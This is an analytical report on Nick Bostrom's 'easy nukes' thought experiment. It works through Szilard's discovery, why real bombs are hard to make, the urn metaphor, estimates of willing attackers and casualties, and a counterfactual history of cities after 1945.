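# The "easy nukes" thought experiment and the search for a defense

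## The scenario and the ideas needed to discuss it

"Easy nukes" is a thought experiment about a world in which one person can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in the journal *Global Policy*. Bostrom acknowledges that the physics is false. He uses the case to ask whether people and institutions could have prevented the destruction of cities if nuclear bombs had been this easy to make.

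### Szilard's walk

The scenario begins with a real event. In September 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, often called the father of nuclear physics, who had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of atoms as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard, and on a walk through London he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* reproduces his recollection that he was crossing a street when it occurred to him that some element might split on absorbing a neutron and give off two neutrons. A large enough mass of that element could sustain the reaction. One splitting would cause two, two would cause four, and the release of energy would grow at every step.

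Bostrom dates the walk to 12 September, though the exact day is uncertain because Szilard told the story in two versions, as the BBC's *A Point of View* notes. The idea came well before the physics needed to carry it out. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, counts five years from the walk to the discovery of fission and twelve to the dropping of the atomic bomb, and Szilard admitted that he did not see at first how anyone would find the right element. In 1933, nobody could have said whether releasing the energy of the atom would be hard or easy.

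Bostrom changes that one fact. In his version, Szilard realizes that arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular way makes a nuclear bomb. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and before long any inventive science student could work it out. Even in the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, people desert their cities and live under brutal police control. Bostrom concludes that, in actual history, "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

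It is fair to call this luck, because the difficulty of making a bomb is a property of matter that no scientist or government chose or could have changed. If there had been an easy way, much the same research would presumably have led to it.

### Why real bombs are hard to make

A real nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the useful isotope, and separating the isotopes takes very large plants because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so people have to make it in reactors.

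The cost of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first bombs, shows roughly how much effort they took. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total through 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. The money went to the following places.

| Site or purpose | Cost (dollars of the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
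| Hanford (plutonium production) | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials such as uranium and graphite | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research, overhead and heavy water plants | $134 million | 7% |

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) concludes from the project's spending that the bomb was at least as much an industrial achievement as a scientific one, though people remember it as scientific. About 80 percent of the money went to the plants that produced fissile material, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked. Nearly three quarters of the total was listed as "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, so most of the money bought the ability to produce bombs in series. He explains Germany's failure to build a bomb in the same way, since German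 physicists were not very far behind in their understanding but Germany never came close to an industrial program.

So a would-be bomb maker who understands the physics perfectly still has nearly all of the work ahead of him. Because only large plants can make the bomb material, governments can also count and guard it. In the imagined world, a bomb needs only glass, metal and batteries, which are in every house, so its maker needs no large plant and governments cannot count or guard the materials.

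In the actual world, only nine states had nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Together they held about 12,187 weapons. Bostrom writes that, so far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one. He adds in a note that the number of people inside a nuclear state who could physically launch a weapon may be quite large. Still, those people are officers in a chain of command, so their access is far more restricted than in the scenario, where anyone who wants a bomb can have one.

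Some private groups have wanted nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) describes how the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried in the 1990s to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian nuclear technology. In the same decade Al Qaeda allegedly tried to buy weapons and nuclear material, and it worked on a design of its own. Both failed. The National Academies rate the probability of nuclear terrorism as low, which they attribute to controls on weapons and materials and to the difficulty of building a device.

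More recent warnings sound graver but mostly concern threats other than a nuclear explosion. UN Geneva's *Nuclear terror threat 'has never been so high'* (2026) quotes Mauro Miedico, director of the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, as saying that the danger is greater than ever, but it also confirms that no nuclear terrorist attack has yet taken place. Miedico's example is a "dirty bomb" carried by a drone. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the example is little evidence of who would destroy a city.

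The failed attempts are more useful here because they are evidence of motive in organized groups. At least two organizations tried but lacked the means. If no group had ever tried, one could suppose that nobody wants to, and easy nukes would be a much less frightening idea. But we can't infer from these attempts how many lone individuals would act, and the thought experiment depends on that number.

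### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Easy nukes would have been a black ball, although real nuclear weapons were a gray one. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because there is no way to un-invent something.

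The urn metaphor has limits, as Bostrom acknowledges. Researchers often have some idea of what a line of work will lead to, so he suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives a clue to its color. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion thread on the paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, one participant objected that the urn makes disaster look inevitable, because anyone who keeps drawing will eventually draw the black ball, but granted that Bostrom does not actually say this. His own claim is conditional in two places.

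Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the world's present form of order.

That present form of order has three features. Governments have limited capacity for preventive policing (finding and stopping people before they act), so no state can make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do what almost everyone condemns. Capacity for global governance is also limited, so states have no reliable way to solve problems together when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary widely too. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would do things that hardly anyone else would consider.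 Bostrom treats this condition as a matter of degree. Even well-run countries that try hard to prevent murder still have murders, and he thinks such failures would have vastly greater consequences if individuals had vastly greater power to destroy.

The "apocalyptic residual" are people who would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them. Such people exist. Roecker (2025), in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, describes the Atomwaffen Division, a now disbanded American extremist group that expressed interest in nuclear weapons as a way to hasten the collapse of civilization. The threat of punishment does little to deter such people, and the National Academies point out that some groups try to provoke retaliation because they hope to start a wider war.

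Bostrom's own argument for the residual relies less on particular groups than on the size of the human population. For almost any action, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of humanity would choose it, and a small fraction of billions is still many people. He lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among the possible motives. Some of these fit his definition badly. An extortionist, for example, hopes to profit and may not be willing to sacrifice much. The people who would use an easy bomb are therefore a somewhat larger group than the apocalyptic residual as he defines it, which makes the scenario worse.

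Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. With a little over eight billion people alive, 15 percent is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of world population, that is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic criterion is equally far outside experience, since world output fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. This criterion matters a good deal for easy nukes because people who flee their cities may survive but produce very little.

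Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. People might accept those countermeasures to avoid something well short of extinction.

Easy nukes is the model case of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. (His other types concern harmful incentives and accidents.) A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive, and vice versa. In the easy nukes case, civilization can fall because hundreds of people each destroy one city, without needing a common plan. A defense that works by breaking up conspiracies may therefore be useless.

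None of this shows that such a technology exists. Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He repeats that position in a later Aeon essay with Matthew van der Merwe, *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the related claim that the world is growing more vulnerable as technology changes. He has not yet seen a data series that shows small groups doing more and more damage. His doubt is about the real trend, so it does not affect the thought experiment, which starts from the assumption that the dangerous technology exists.

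### Two ways for the danger to end

Bostrom distinguishes between closing a vulnerability and stabilizing the world against it. The vulnerability opens when someone discovers the easy bomb. It closes if technology lets people affordably stop nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage, or if people lose the ability to make the bomb, for instance because civilization has fallen so far that nobody can produce the parts. Even then, he notes, bombs made earlier could remain a danger. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

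Stabilizing, by contrast, leaves the bomb possible and cities fragile but changes society so that the catastrophe does not happen. Bostrom considers four ways to do this, which are restricting technology, changing people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance. He expects little from the first two as general solutions and relies mostly on policing and governance, including, at the extreme, constant surveillance of everyone. He gives no overall judgment on whether such measures are desirable. They would also have to be maintained, because the recipe for the bomb would still work if policing lapsed.

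This makes it important to know whether protection is possible. If cities could survive the explosions, or if guards could reliably catch the bombs on their way, the vulnerability would disappear and the case for watching everybody would lose its best example. Bostrom says almost nothing about this, except for a parenthesis saying that protective technology "may not be" possible for nuclear weapons. The specific countermeasures he discusses are secrecy, control of materials, deterrence, caution and surveillance. He doesn't mention shelters or radiation detectors at the entrances to cities. He may well be right, but someone has to make the case and test it.

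This report uses two terms to keep the tests apart. A *defense* stops a finished bomb or limits its effects, as shelter, detection and interception do. A *remedy* acts earlier or elsewhere, on knowledge, materials, people or the layout of cities. This division does not exactly match Bostrom's distinction between closing the vulnerability and only stabilizing the world, because a remedy can do either. Removing every battery from the world would do the first, and good policing would do the second.

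Any test of a defense depends on how easy the bomb is to make, how powerful it is and how many people would use it, so we have to fix those assumptions first. We can then trace history forward from 1945 to see how much destruction there is to prevent. Shelter is the first defense to consider, because if a city could withstand the explosion, nobody would need to find the bomb. Detection and interception come next. If these defenses fail, the remaining options are to restrict knowledge and materials, police the users, and finally spread the population so thinly that there are no cities to destroy.

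## Setting the assumptions on ease, yield and willing users

Bostrom describes more than one version of the easy bomb, and some might not bring down civilization. In "very easy nukes", "any halfwit" can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. He is certain that this version would be a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks this might fall just short of a civilizational vulnerability because the great majority of cities could escape destruction, although a well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous.

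A bomb's yield is the energy of its explosion, usually measured in kilotons or megatons of TNT. A megaton is a thousand kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, reached 15 megatons, about 1,000 times as much and more than double what its designers had calculated.

For Bostrom, the more destructive a single incident is, the less easy it has to be to cause for civilization to be at risk. In his example, "moderately easy bio-doom", five people again work for a year, but they produce a disease agent that kills billions from a single release. Only one team anywhere has to succeed, so he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. The small bomb takes just as much work, but very many teams would have to succeed to bring civilization down.

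### Counting the explosions

We can put this trade-off into a formula:

expected detonations = people with access × share willing × share of those who try × technical success × (1 − interception rate)

People with access are those who know the method and can get the materials. The share willing is the fraction of them who would destroy a city if they could. Some willing people never try, some bombs fail to explode, and police or guards stop some of the rest. Because the terms multiply, cutting any one of them tenfold cuts the number of explosions tenfold.

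The world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950. If everyone had access, one person in a million was willing, all of the willing tried, every bomb worked and nobody intercepted any of them, there would be 2,500 explosions. If each killed 100,000 people, 250 million would die, or 10 percent of humanity. That is below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent, which in 1950 would have meant 375 million deaths.

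The figure of 100,000 deaths per bomb is close to the death tolls of 1945. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Myth of the Lone Villain* (2012), gives 100,000 to 400,000 deaths for Hiroshima and Nagasaki together, or 50,000 to 200,000 per bomb. For hydrogen bombs, the table below assumes a million deaths each, a round number for a large city.

| Share willing | Deaths per bomb | Bombs per attacker | Explosions | Total deaths | Share of humanity |
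|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 1 | 2,500 | 250 million | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 500 million | 20% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 1 | 250 | 25 million | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 1 | 250 | 250 million | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 2 | 500 | 500 million | 20% |

The size of the population makes no difference to the last column. If everyone has access and nothing goes wrong for the attackers, the share of humanity killed is the share willing, times the bombs per attacker, times the deaths per bomb. If one person in a million attacks and each attacker kills 100,000 people, a tenth of humanity dies, whether the world has 2.5 billion people or eight billion. For the toll to reach 15 percent, each attacker would have to kill 150,000 people, or 1.5 million if only one person in ten million attacks.

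These numbers fall quickly when conditions are less favorable to the attackers. If half of the willing people try, half of the bombs work and police stop a fifth of the attacks, the 2,500 explosions become 500 and the deaths fall to 50 million, or 2 percent. (The section on surveillance discusses whether police could stop many more than a fifth.) Access matters just as much. In Bostrom's story, the method starts among physicists and spreads to science students. While only one person in a hundred knows it, the assumptions that gave 2,500 explosions give 25.

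By the same formula, moderately easy nukes may not qualify. If 2,500 willing people needed to work in teams of five, they could form at most 500 teams, and only if they all found one another. At a guess of 30,000 deaths for each small bomb, one bomb per team would kill 15 million people, or 0.6 percent of humanity.

These numbers are averages, but in the main case, if thousands of people decide independently, the actual number of explosions would rarely differ from 2,500 by more than about a hundred. The uncertainty comes mainly from the inputs, above all the share of people willing to cause an explosion.

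### Deaths and economic collapse

The table overstates deaths in one respect, because it assumes that the average number of deaths per bomb stays the same however many bombs go off. In 1950, roughly 30 percent of people, or about 750 million, lived in towns and cities. Killing 250 million of them would mean killing a third, and reaching the threshold would mean killing half. After the largest cities are destroyed, later bombs fall on smaller towns or on ruins, so the average must drop. With hydrogen bombs and one willing person in a million, the formula gives an impossible 2.5 billion deaths, which is everyone alive, though the true number would almost certainly pass the threshold.

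So explosions alone would kill 15 percent of the population only if the bombs are very powerful, attackers strike repeatedly, or willing people are more common than one in a million. In the main case, hunger and disease could make up the difference by killing another 125 million people after 250 million direct deaths.

Bostrom's economic criterion, a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade, is easier to meet. In the mildest row of the table, 250 atomic bombs kill 25 million people. Physical destruction on that scale would probably not halve world output for ten years. Germany and Japan lost many of their cities in the Second World War and passed their prewar output during the 1950s, but they could rebuild because the bombing had stopped. In the easy nukes world, people could still make bombs, and any rebuilt city would be a new target. If people abandoned the cities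 and stayed away, and if the cities had produced more than half of world output, the economic threshold would be met with only 1 percent of humanity dead.

The death criterion depends mainly on yield and the number of attackers. The economic criterion depends mainly on how frightened people are and for how long, which is much harder to calculate. A defense that saves most lives could still fail if people remain too afraid to live and work in cities.

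### How many people would do it

Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but he gives no data for this figure. Nobody has measured it directly, and indirect evidence of several kinds points to very different figures.

Counting only terrorists gives the lowest estimate of how many people would be willing users. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would likely have used them. But few people in such groups take part in suicidal mass killings. Nineteen hijackers carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, roughly one in 300 million of the world's population of about six billion at the time. Even if a thousand others would have done the same, the share would be only about one in six million.

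This count leaves out people who act alone, whom an easy bomb would empower most, and people whom no organization would trust. On the other hand, some terrorists would refuse to use such a weapon. *Who shapes global risk* summarizes an argument by the philosopher Émile Torres that most conventional terrorists would not kill everyone, because a rebel who wants to free his country needs his countrymen alive. The argument works well for weapons that would end humanity but less well for easy nukes, since a rebel could destroy the enemy's capital and leave his own people unharmed.

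Mass killers are closer to what the scenario requires, because many act alone and expect to die. Suppose a country of 300 million people has six indiscriminate public massacres a year, which is the same order of magnitude as the recent American rate. That is one killer per 50 million people each year, or about one per million over fifty years. The agreement with Bostrom's figure is partly a coincidence. The United States has far more of these attacks than most rich countries, so the world rate may be lower. Many killers also choose a particular school or workplace because of a grievance, and we do not know how many of them would want to kill a whole city.

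In his essay, Kelly notes while making a different point that one person can kill many hundreds with old methods such as fire, poison or sinking a boat. Nearly everyone has had access to these methods for centuries, but very few people have used them this way. Either few people want to kill hundreds of strangers, or even these methods take more skill and nerve than we might think.

Airline pilots already have the means to kill over a hundred people at once. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, deliberately flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators have blamed pilots' deliberate acts for only a handful of airliner crashes in recent decades, and governments or airlines have disputed some of those findings. If we assume 300,000 pilots at any time and one such crash every five years, the rate is one pilot in 1.5 million per year,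 or one in 50,000 over a thirty-year career.

This is twenty times Bostrom's figure, and it comes from a group that airlines screen for mental illness. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a suicidal pilot may care little whether the passengers live or die, whereas someone who builds a bomb and carries it into a city intends to kill people. The pilot also needs no preparation, since flying the aircraft is already his job. The share of people who try, as used in the formula, may therefore depend on how little effort it takes, which would make a bomb that can be built at a kitchen sink in an afternoon more dangerous than the same bomb if it took a month.

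Surveys are poor at finding very rare people. The most direct question appears in an online forum poll, *LessWrong*'s *Thought experiment given a button to terminate all humanity*. In the comments, one person who voted no added that there would be nothing wrong with pressing the button, and another asked whoever had voted yes to explain why. Forum members chose whether to vote, and clicking "yes" has no consequences, so we can learn almost nothing from the poll about how many people would act.

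Larger surveys ask about milder views. *Public opinion on civil war in the USA as of mid-2024* reports that 3.6 percent of Americans agreed strongly or very strongly that the country "needs a civil war to set things right". Hardly any of these people, who make up 36,000 in every million, have taken up arms. Psychologists have developed a "Need for Chaos" scale to measure a destructive mindset. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* notes that in earlier research most people scored very low, and that the lowest possible score was the most common on the seven-item version. The pattern fits the idea of a small destructive minority, but agreeing with a statement doesn't show that someone would act on it.

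Sample size is a more basic obstacle. The civil war survey had 8,185 respondents. If one person in a million would destroy a city, the chance that the sample included even one of them is less than 1 percent. If a survey of that size asked the question and nobody said yes, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true share was below about one in 2,700. A few respondents who answer carelessly or as a joke would outnumber any real cases.

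The behavioral evidence ranges from one person in 300 million to one in 50,000. The later tests use one in a million as the main case because it is a reasonable figure somewhere in the middle of that range, and one in ten million as a more cautious case. Both are shares of people over a lifetime. The share could change after the first attack, since Bostrom expects such destruction to become more likely once one bombing has made the idea familiar everywhere, as seems to happen with some mass shootings.

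Halving the number of willing people would halve the expected number of explosions, but Bostrom estimates that it would lower the risk of devastation from Type-1 technologies in general by only 5 or 10 percent. This is because we do not know, within several powers of ten, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Halving the number of willing people prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the old number and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, the chance that the required number falls in that gap is about 10 percent, and if it spans six, about 5 percent.

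### How soon the explosions would come

The formula so far does not include time, but a society that loses 2,500 city centers in a year is in a different position from one that loses them over a lifetime. The physician John Sotos built a simple model that includes time in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). The paper is mainly about engineered disease, but its mathematics applies to any technology that can end a civilization.

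The model has two parameters. E is the number of actors who can end civilization, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. The actors decide independently, and civilization ends the first time anyone acts. Each actor refrains in a given year with probability 1 − P, so the chance that civilization survives y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median lifetime is the value of y at which this chance is one half. For small P, it is about 0.7 / (E × P) years, where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded.

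Suppose a million people could end civilization and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing it. Civilization's median lifetime is then 700 years. But policymakers might care about a much smaller risk than 50 percent, and the chance of collapse reaches 1 percent after ten years. With a thousand actors, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year, the median lifetime is about eight months.

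Sotos gauged how large E could become in biology by counting the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He grants that far fewer people engineer organisms, so the count covers people with relevant skills and is weak evidence of who could build a weapon today. For nuclear weapons he puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. P in his model is no better known than the share of willing people in Bostrom's scenario.

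Easy nukes differ from this model because one explosion does not end civilization. Suppose that the 2,500 attackers of 1950, one in every million people, spread their attacks evenly over fifty years. There would be 50 explosions a year, and Sotos's formula gives a median wait of about five days for the first one. But at that rate it would take 75 years to reach the 3,750 atomic explosions needed for the death threshold, even if each one killed 100,000 people. If all 2,500 attacked within the first year instead, there would be about seven explosions a day.

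The slower pace gives governments more time to respond. But losing 50 city centers a year would presumably make people leave cities long before deaths reached 15 percent, so the economic threshold would be reached first.

Several of Sotos's assumptions are too optimistic. He holds the number of actors, E, constant, but if it grew by 1 percent a year, a median lifetime of 600 years would shrink to about 190. He also gives every actor the same P, but someone who learns the technology in order to end civilization has a P close to 1, and one such person is enough to bring the median lifetime in his model to zero. In the easy nukes world, a person like that destroys only one or a few cities, so the scenario depends on there being many of them.

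He also suggests that short lifetimes could explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilizations. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) starts from that absence and infers a compatible lifespan. If intelligent life arises easily, the lack of contact implies that technological civilizations typically last no more than about 5,000 years. This is weak support for Sotos, because the limit depends on that optimistic assumption. If intelligent life is rare, civilizations could last much longer and we could still find no signs of them. Even if the limit were firm, we would not know what had ended those civilizations.

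### Whether individuals are becoming more destructive

Some writers doubt that technology is moving toward anything like easy nukes. In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, Kelly proposes that one person's power to kill others has not increased over time. He asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill alone, and found nothing that raised the number above the hundreds. For teams, he divides the deaths by the number of people involved. The September 11 attacks killed at most about 150 people per hijacker. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, so the atomic bombs killed about one person, and no more than ten, for each person who worked on them.

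Kelly admits that he did not properly search the records of mass killings. His ratio for the Manhattan Project is also open to objection, because the effort of building a weapon is separate from the effort of using it, and a small crew can drop a bomb once it exists.

Robin Hanson's blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* supports his doubts by quoting Kelly and a 2018 tweet by the researcher Anders Sandberg. Sandberg had plotted the military historian T. N. Dupuy's index of the theoretical lethality of weapons and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. A reader commented on the post that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build, which is a fair objection to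 measuring lethality per dollar.

Theoretical lethality can also be a poor guide to actual deaths. The Strategist's *Reader response* (2012) reports another of Dupuy's findings, that average daily casualty rates in major battles fell as weapons became more lethal, probably because armies spread out. A later section considers spreading out whole populations.

None of these three writers offers a full data series, so the absence of a trend is not well established either. If they are right, their evidence counts against the claim that something like easy nukes is on its way, but not against a thought experiment that stipulates the easy bomb. Kelly's explanation for the missing trend fits the scenario rather well. He argues that killing large numbers of people takes cooperation, and that the more people a killer has to recruit, the more resistance he meets. An easy bomb would remove this protection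 because its user would not need recruits.

Regardless of any trend, Hanson also worries that extreme and unlikely scenarios may make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every scenario in which too little government destroys the world, someone could construct another in which too much government does, and he thinks weighing one against the other may be very hard.

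## Working out what would have happened after 1945

Bostrom tells the history of the easy bomb in a few paragraphs, from its discovery to the abandoned cities. He stipulates that the bomb works and that its materials are everywhere. The rest is inference about what people and governments would do, and most of the steps can be compared with some real history.

The outcome depends partly on when the method is discovered. In Bostrom's version it grows out of Szilard's idea of 1933, so it spreads in the years when Germany rearmed, Italy invaded Ethiopia, Spain fought a civil war and Japan invaded China. Many governments would doubt the early reports, because nobody had yet seen a nuclear explosion. If the method instead became public in August 1945, nobody would need convincing, because the bombing of Hiroshima had just shown what such a bomb does. In *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), an article he began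 three days after the bombing, Bertrand Russell called for "new political thinking".

People at the time had already imagined something like easy nukes. In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell recalled a rumor from before Hiroshima that once physicists split the atom, almost anybody could make the weapon, including "some lonely lunatic in a laboratory".

The stages below use the 1945 date because we know which wars and revolts actually followed. An easy bomb in the 1930s would have changed the Second World War, making the later historical record a much less reliable guide.

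### Every government gets the bomb

If the method is public by the autumn of 1945, it is fairly safe to infer that every government that wants the bomb could have it within months. In reality, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bostrom notes that spies helped, and that without them it would have taken another year or two. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The slowest part was generally producing fissile material, which the easy bomb does not need.

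The 51 countries that founded the United Nations in 1945 would have had the bomb, and so would movements that merely claimed to be governments. Sukarno declared Indonesia independent on 17 August 1945, and Ho Chi Minh declared Vietnam independent on 2 September. The Netherlands and France then spent years fighting to recover these colonies.

Hardly any of these governments had long-range bombers, and intercontinental missiles did not exist, so most would have relied on ships, trucks and agents to deliver a bomb. An attack by a state would therefore have looked much like an attack by a private person.

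### The bomb enters the wars of 1945 to 1950

If nuclear bombs had been easy to make, people could have used them in many conflicts after 1945. China and Greece had civil wars until 1949, the partition of India in 1947 set off mass killing, and colonial powers fought revolts in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. We have to infer whether the people fighting would have used nuclear bombs, and the evidence is mixed.

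In China, the Nationalists and the Communists had each accepted about as many civilian deaths as an atomic bomb would cause. In 1938, the Nationalist government broke the dikes of the Yellow River to slow the Japanese army, and the flood killed hundreds of thousands of Chinese civilians. In 1948, the Communists besieged Changchun, and probably more than 100,000 people starved.

Other fighters had reasons to hold back. The Greek Communists controlled mountains rather than large cities, so a bomb would have let them destroy Athens, but they hoped to govern it. In Palestine, the Irgun, a Jewish underground group, bombed the King David Hotel in 1946, killing 91 people. It said afterward that it had telephoned warnings, which suggests it saw some advantage in limiting the deaths, or appearing to.

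During the partition of India in 1947, local gangs and neighbors did much of the killing and chose their victims by religion. Estimates of the dead run from 200,000 to two million. A bomb in a mixed city such as Lahore would have killed Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs alike, which might have restrained some people at first. But nearly all the Hindus and Sikhs fled Lahore within months, and a bomber could then have attacked one community without killing his own.

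If these wars had involved 50 nuclear explosions (a guess) and each had killed 100,000 people, five million people would have died. That is 0.2 percent of humanity, and far fewer than died in the Second World War. The wars of the late 1940s could not have devastated civilization unless they had drawn in the great powers.

If the discovery had come in the 1930s, this stage would have been much worse. By the end of the Second World War, governments were already destroying cities with conventional weapons. In one night in March 1945, about 300 American bombers killed some 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiaries. The same governments would very likely have been willing to use a single bomb with the same effect, unless they feared retaliation.

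### Individuals begin to use it

Some people are still angry or deranged after a war ends. The years after 1945 include real cases of some of the motives on Bostrom's list.

The clearest case is Nakam, a group that about fifty Jewish survivors of the Holocaust formed in 1945 to take revenge. They planned to poison the water supply of German cities and kill as many Germans as the Germans had killed Jews. The plan failed when the British arrested the group's leader, Abba Kovner, on his way back to Europe. In 1946 members poisoned bread for a camp of German prisoners. Many prisoners fell ill, but no deaths are known. So within months of the war's end, a small group was willing to kill on the scale of a city and lacked only the means to do it.

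Private motives could also be enough. In 1949 Albert Guay, a Canadian jeweler, had a bomb placed on an airliner to kill his wife, and it killed all 23 people on board. George Metesky, who had a grudge against a New York power company, planted more than thirty small bombs in the city between 1940 and 1956. He injured people but killed nobody, and we can't tell whether he would have wanted a larger bomb. Most people with a grudge presumably want to hurt someone in particular.

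Extortion would not require a bomb. In 1974 somebody demanded $200,000 from Boston, claiming to have hidden a nuclear weapon there. It was a hoax, and few people had reason to expect otherwise. In the easy nukes world, every such threat would be believable after the first real explosion, so anyone could make a city evacuate by mailing a letter.

Curiosity is the motive with the weakest support. Bostrom compares the possible bombers with malicious hackers, some of whom seem to act from curiosity and some of whom have crippled city services for ransom. He concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. A curious person could also satisfy that curiosity by exploding the bomb in a desert.

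With one willing person in a million, the earlier estimate was 2,500 explosions over fifty years, or 50 a year. The cases above make it plausible that there would have been some explosions, but we can't tell from them whether there would have been 50 a year or five.

### People leave the cities

The world had so few large cities in 1950 that a few hundred explosions could have struck most of them. UN-Habitat's *Global State of Metropolis 2020* (2020) estimates that about 300 million people lived in metropolises that year, defined as urban areas with at least 300,000 inhabitants. There were roughly 300 of these, averaging about a million people each. The United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) also gives figures for smaller places.

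| Where people lived in 1950 | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolises (300,000 or more) | 300 million | 12% |
| All cities (50,000 or more) | 500 million | 20% |
| Towns (5,000 or more, less dense than cities) | 1,000 million | 40% |
| Rural areas | 1,000 million | 40% |

The second row includes most of the first. The previous section's figure of 30 percent for towns and cities uses national definitions of "urban", which vary a good deal. The United Nations' *Growth of the world's urban and rural population, 1920* (1969) warns that these differences give such estimates considerable margins of error.

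Suppose that 300 attackers each bomb one of 300 metropolises, picked independently and at random. The chance that a given metropolis escapes is (299/300)^300, or about 37 percent, so the attackers would hit about 190 different cities, some of them more than once. At 100,000 deaths per bomb, they would kill at most 30 million people, or 1.2 percent of humanity.

Even hydrogen bombs would not reach the death threshold this way. If everyone in all 300 metropolises died, the toll would be 300 million, below the 1950 threshold of 375 million.

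The smaller bombs would also leave much of a large city standing. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed four square miles, according to an editorial note to Russell's article. The County of London, the inner part of the city, covered 117 square miles and had about 3.3 million people. Four square miles held about 115,000 of them on average, and the other 3.2 million would have to decide whether to stay.

Many people would leave the cities. According to the American survey of the bombing of Japan, about 8.5 million people left Japanese cities during the war. In September 1939 the British government moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, out of its cities in a few days, before any bombs had fallen. By January 1940 nearly half had gone home because the bombers had not come. Hiroshima had regained its prewar population by the late 1950s. People return when they think the danger has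 passed, but it would never pass if nuclear bombs were easy to make.

Businesses would have trouble staying in cities even if their workers were willing to. After a single day of attacks on September 11, 2001, many insurers in the richest country in the world stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a law under which the government shares the losses. No government could make such a promise if dozens of cities were destroyed every year, and without insurance few banks would lend money for a factory or an apartment building. Trade would also shrink, because any ship might carry a bomb and the great ports are cities that could be destroyed too.

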